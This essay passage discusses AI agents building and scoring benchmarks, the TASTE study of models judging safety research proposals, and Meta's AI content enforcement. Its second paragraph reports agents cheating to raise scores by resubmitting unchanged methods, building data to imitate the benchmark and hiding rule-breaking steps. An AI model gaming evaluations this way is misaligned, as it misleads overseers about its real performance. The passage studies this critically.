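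Cheap mitigation by AI agents makes a new benchmark more valuable. A team that spends a million dollars on a good test of emotional reliance could give it to agents the next day instead of paying people for months of trial and error. But the agents would need a test that scores a model within hours, so it would have to measure replies or simulated conversations rather than what happens to users months later.

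Agents also sometimes cheat to raise their scores. Chen and colleagues excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which monitoring detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, some built training data to imitate the benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Cheating is easier to catch when the rules are precise and the team has a hidden benchmark to check against, but teams have neither for a harm that nobody can measure well.

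### Judging research without an answer key

If the most serious misallocation is a failure to fund research on measurement, AI could help by recognising which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The labels are experienced researchers' opinions, because no one knows how the proposed projects would turn out.

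Those labels were hard to get. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals, with four people reading each one. At first, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. They discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone didn't help (49%), but agreement rose to 68% on judgements in which researchers said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two proposals differed by at least 2 points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experts would agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

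The reading and discussion took about 90 hours of researchers' time. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the 92 labels would cost about $13,500, or $147 each. Experts would still disagree with the labels in almost a quarter of their verdicts.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the label 60% of the time. All the others, including the more recent Claude Opus 5, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With 92 pairs, guessing usually scores between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little, but every model scored well below the experts' 77%.

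The researchers gave the models a rubric with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models did so anyway. Hiding the question raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. Models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places. A clear written policy therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will follow it, and a company would need human labels to notice when it doesn't.

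A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that the test underestimates both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models, which couldn't search the web. With more time, both might well judge better, but the human labels would cost more.

TASTE is only indirect evidence about harm labels. Judging whether a chatbot encouraged someone's delusion is probably easier than predicting which research will matter, and Claude Opus 4.5 matched human ratings fairly well in the disempowerment study. But in both tasks, developers can't check a judge against the facts when the outcome is unknown, so they have to rely on experts who may disagree.

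### The first results from Meta

Meta is replacing some human content moderation with AI judges, and has published early results. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists them in this order:

- Scams: one system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal people's login details, none of which any review team had caught.
- Adult sexual solicitation: AI found more than twice as much as human reviewers did, and made over 60% fewer mistakes.
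- Impersonation: user reports of accounts posing as well-known people fell by 80%.

Two of the three harms on the list involve a checkable fact, such as whether a website really belongs to the shop named on it. The third is close to nudity, which software has been good at recognising since 2018. Hate speech, bullying and self-harm are not on the list. This fits the idea that AI judges first help with harms that were already fairly easy to define.

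It is weak support, however, because a company will publicise its most impressive results, and the list doesn't show how much Meta spends on each harm. Scams also cost users money and bring complaints, which would be reason enough for Meta to start with them. Only a company that can see more than the text of a post can label scams easily.

The new systems could help most with harms that depend on language and context. Meta's AI now covers languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier systems covered about 80 languages, and Meta reports that it can interpret regional code words, slang and emojis. That would make it cheaper to recognise a coded insult in Hausa, which has few human annotators. Meta gives no results for hate speech in any language, so it isn't yet clear whether users are better protected from it.

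People still write Meta's policies, test its AI systems and make the most consequential decisions, including final appeals when Meta disables an account. Before Meta lets a system enforce the rules, it compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This can show whether the system applies the policy as well as they do, but it can't detect harm that the policy leaves out, such as the discouraging but accurate vaccine stories on Facebook.

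Meta has also begun using AI to measure prevalence. In March 2026, it announced that this would affect its next reports, so its mid-2026 figures may already depend partly on AI labels. If similar models both remove posts and measure what remains, an insult that neither detects will stay online without raising the published prevalence. To find such posts, people would have to check a sample of the content that the AI labelled harmless.
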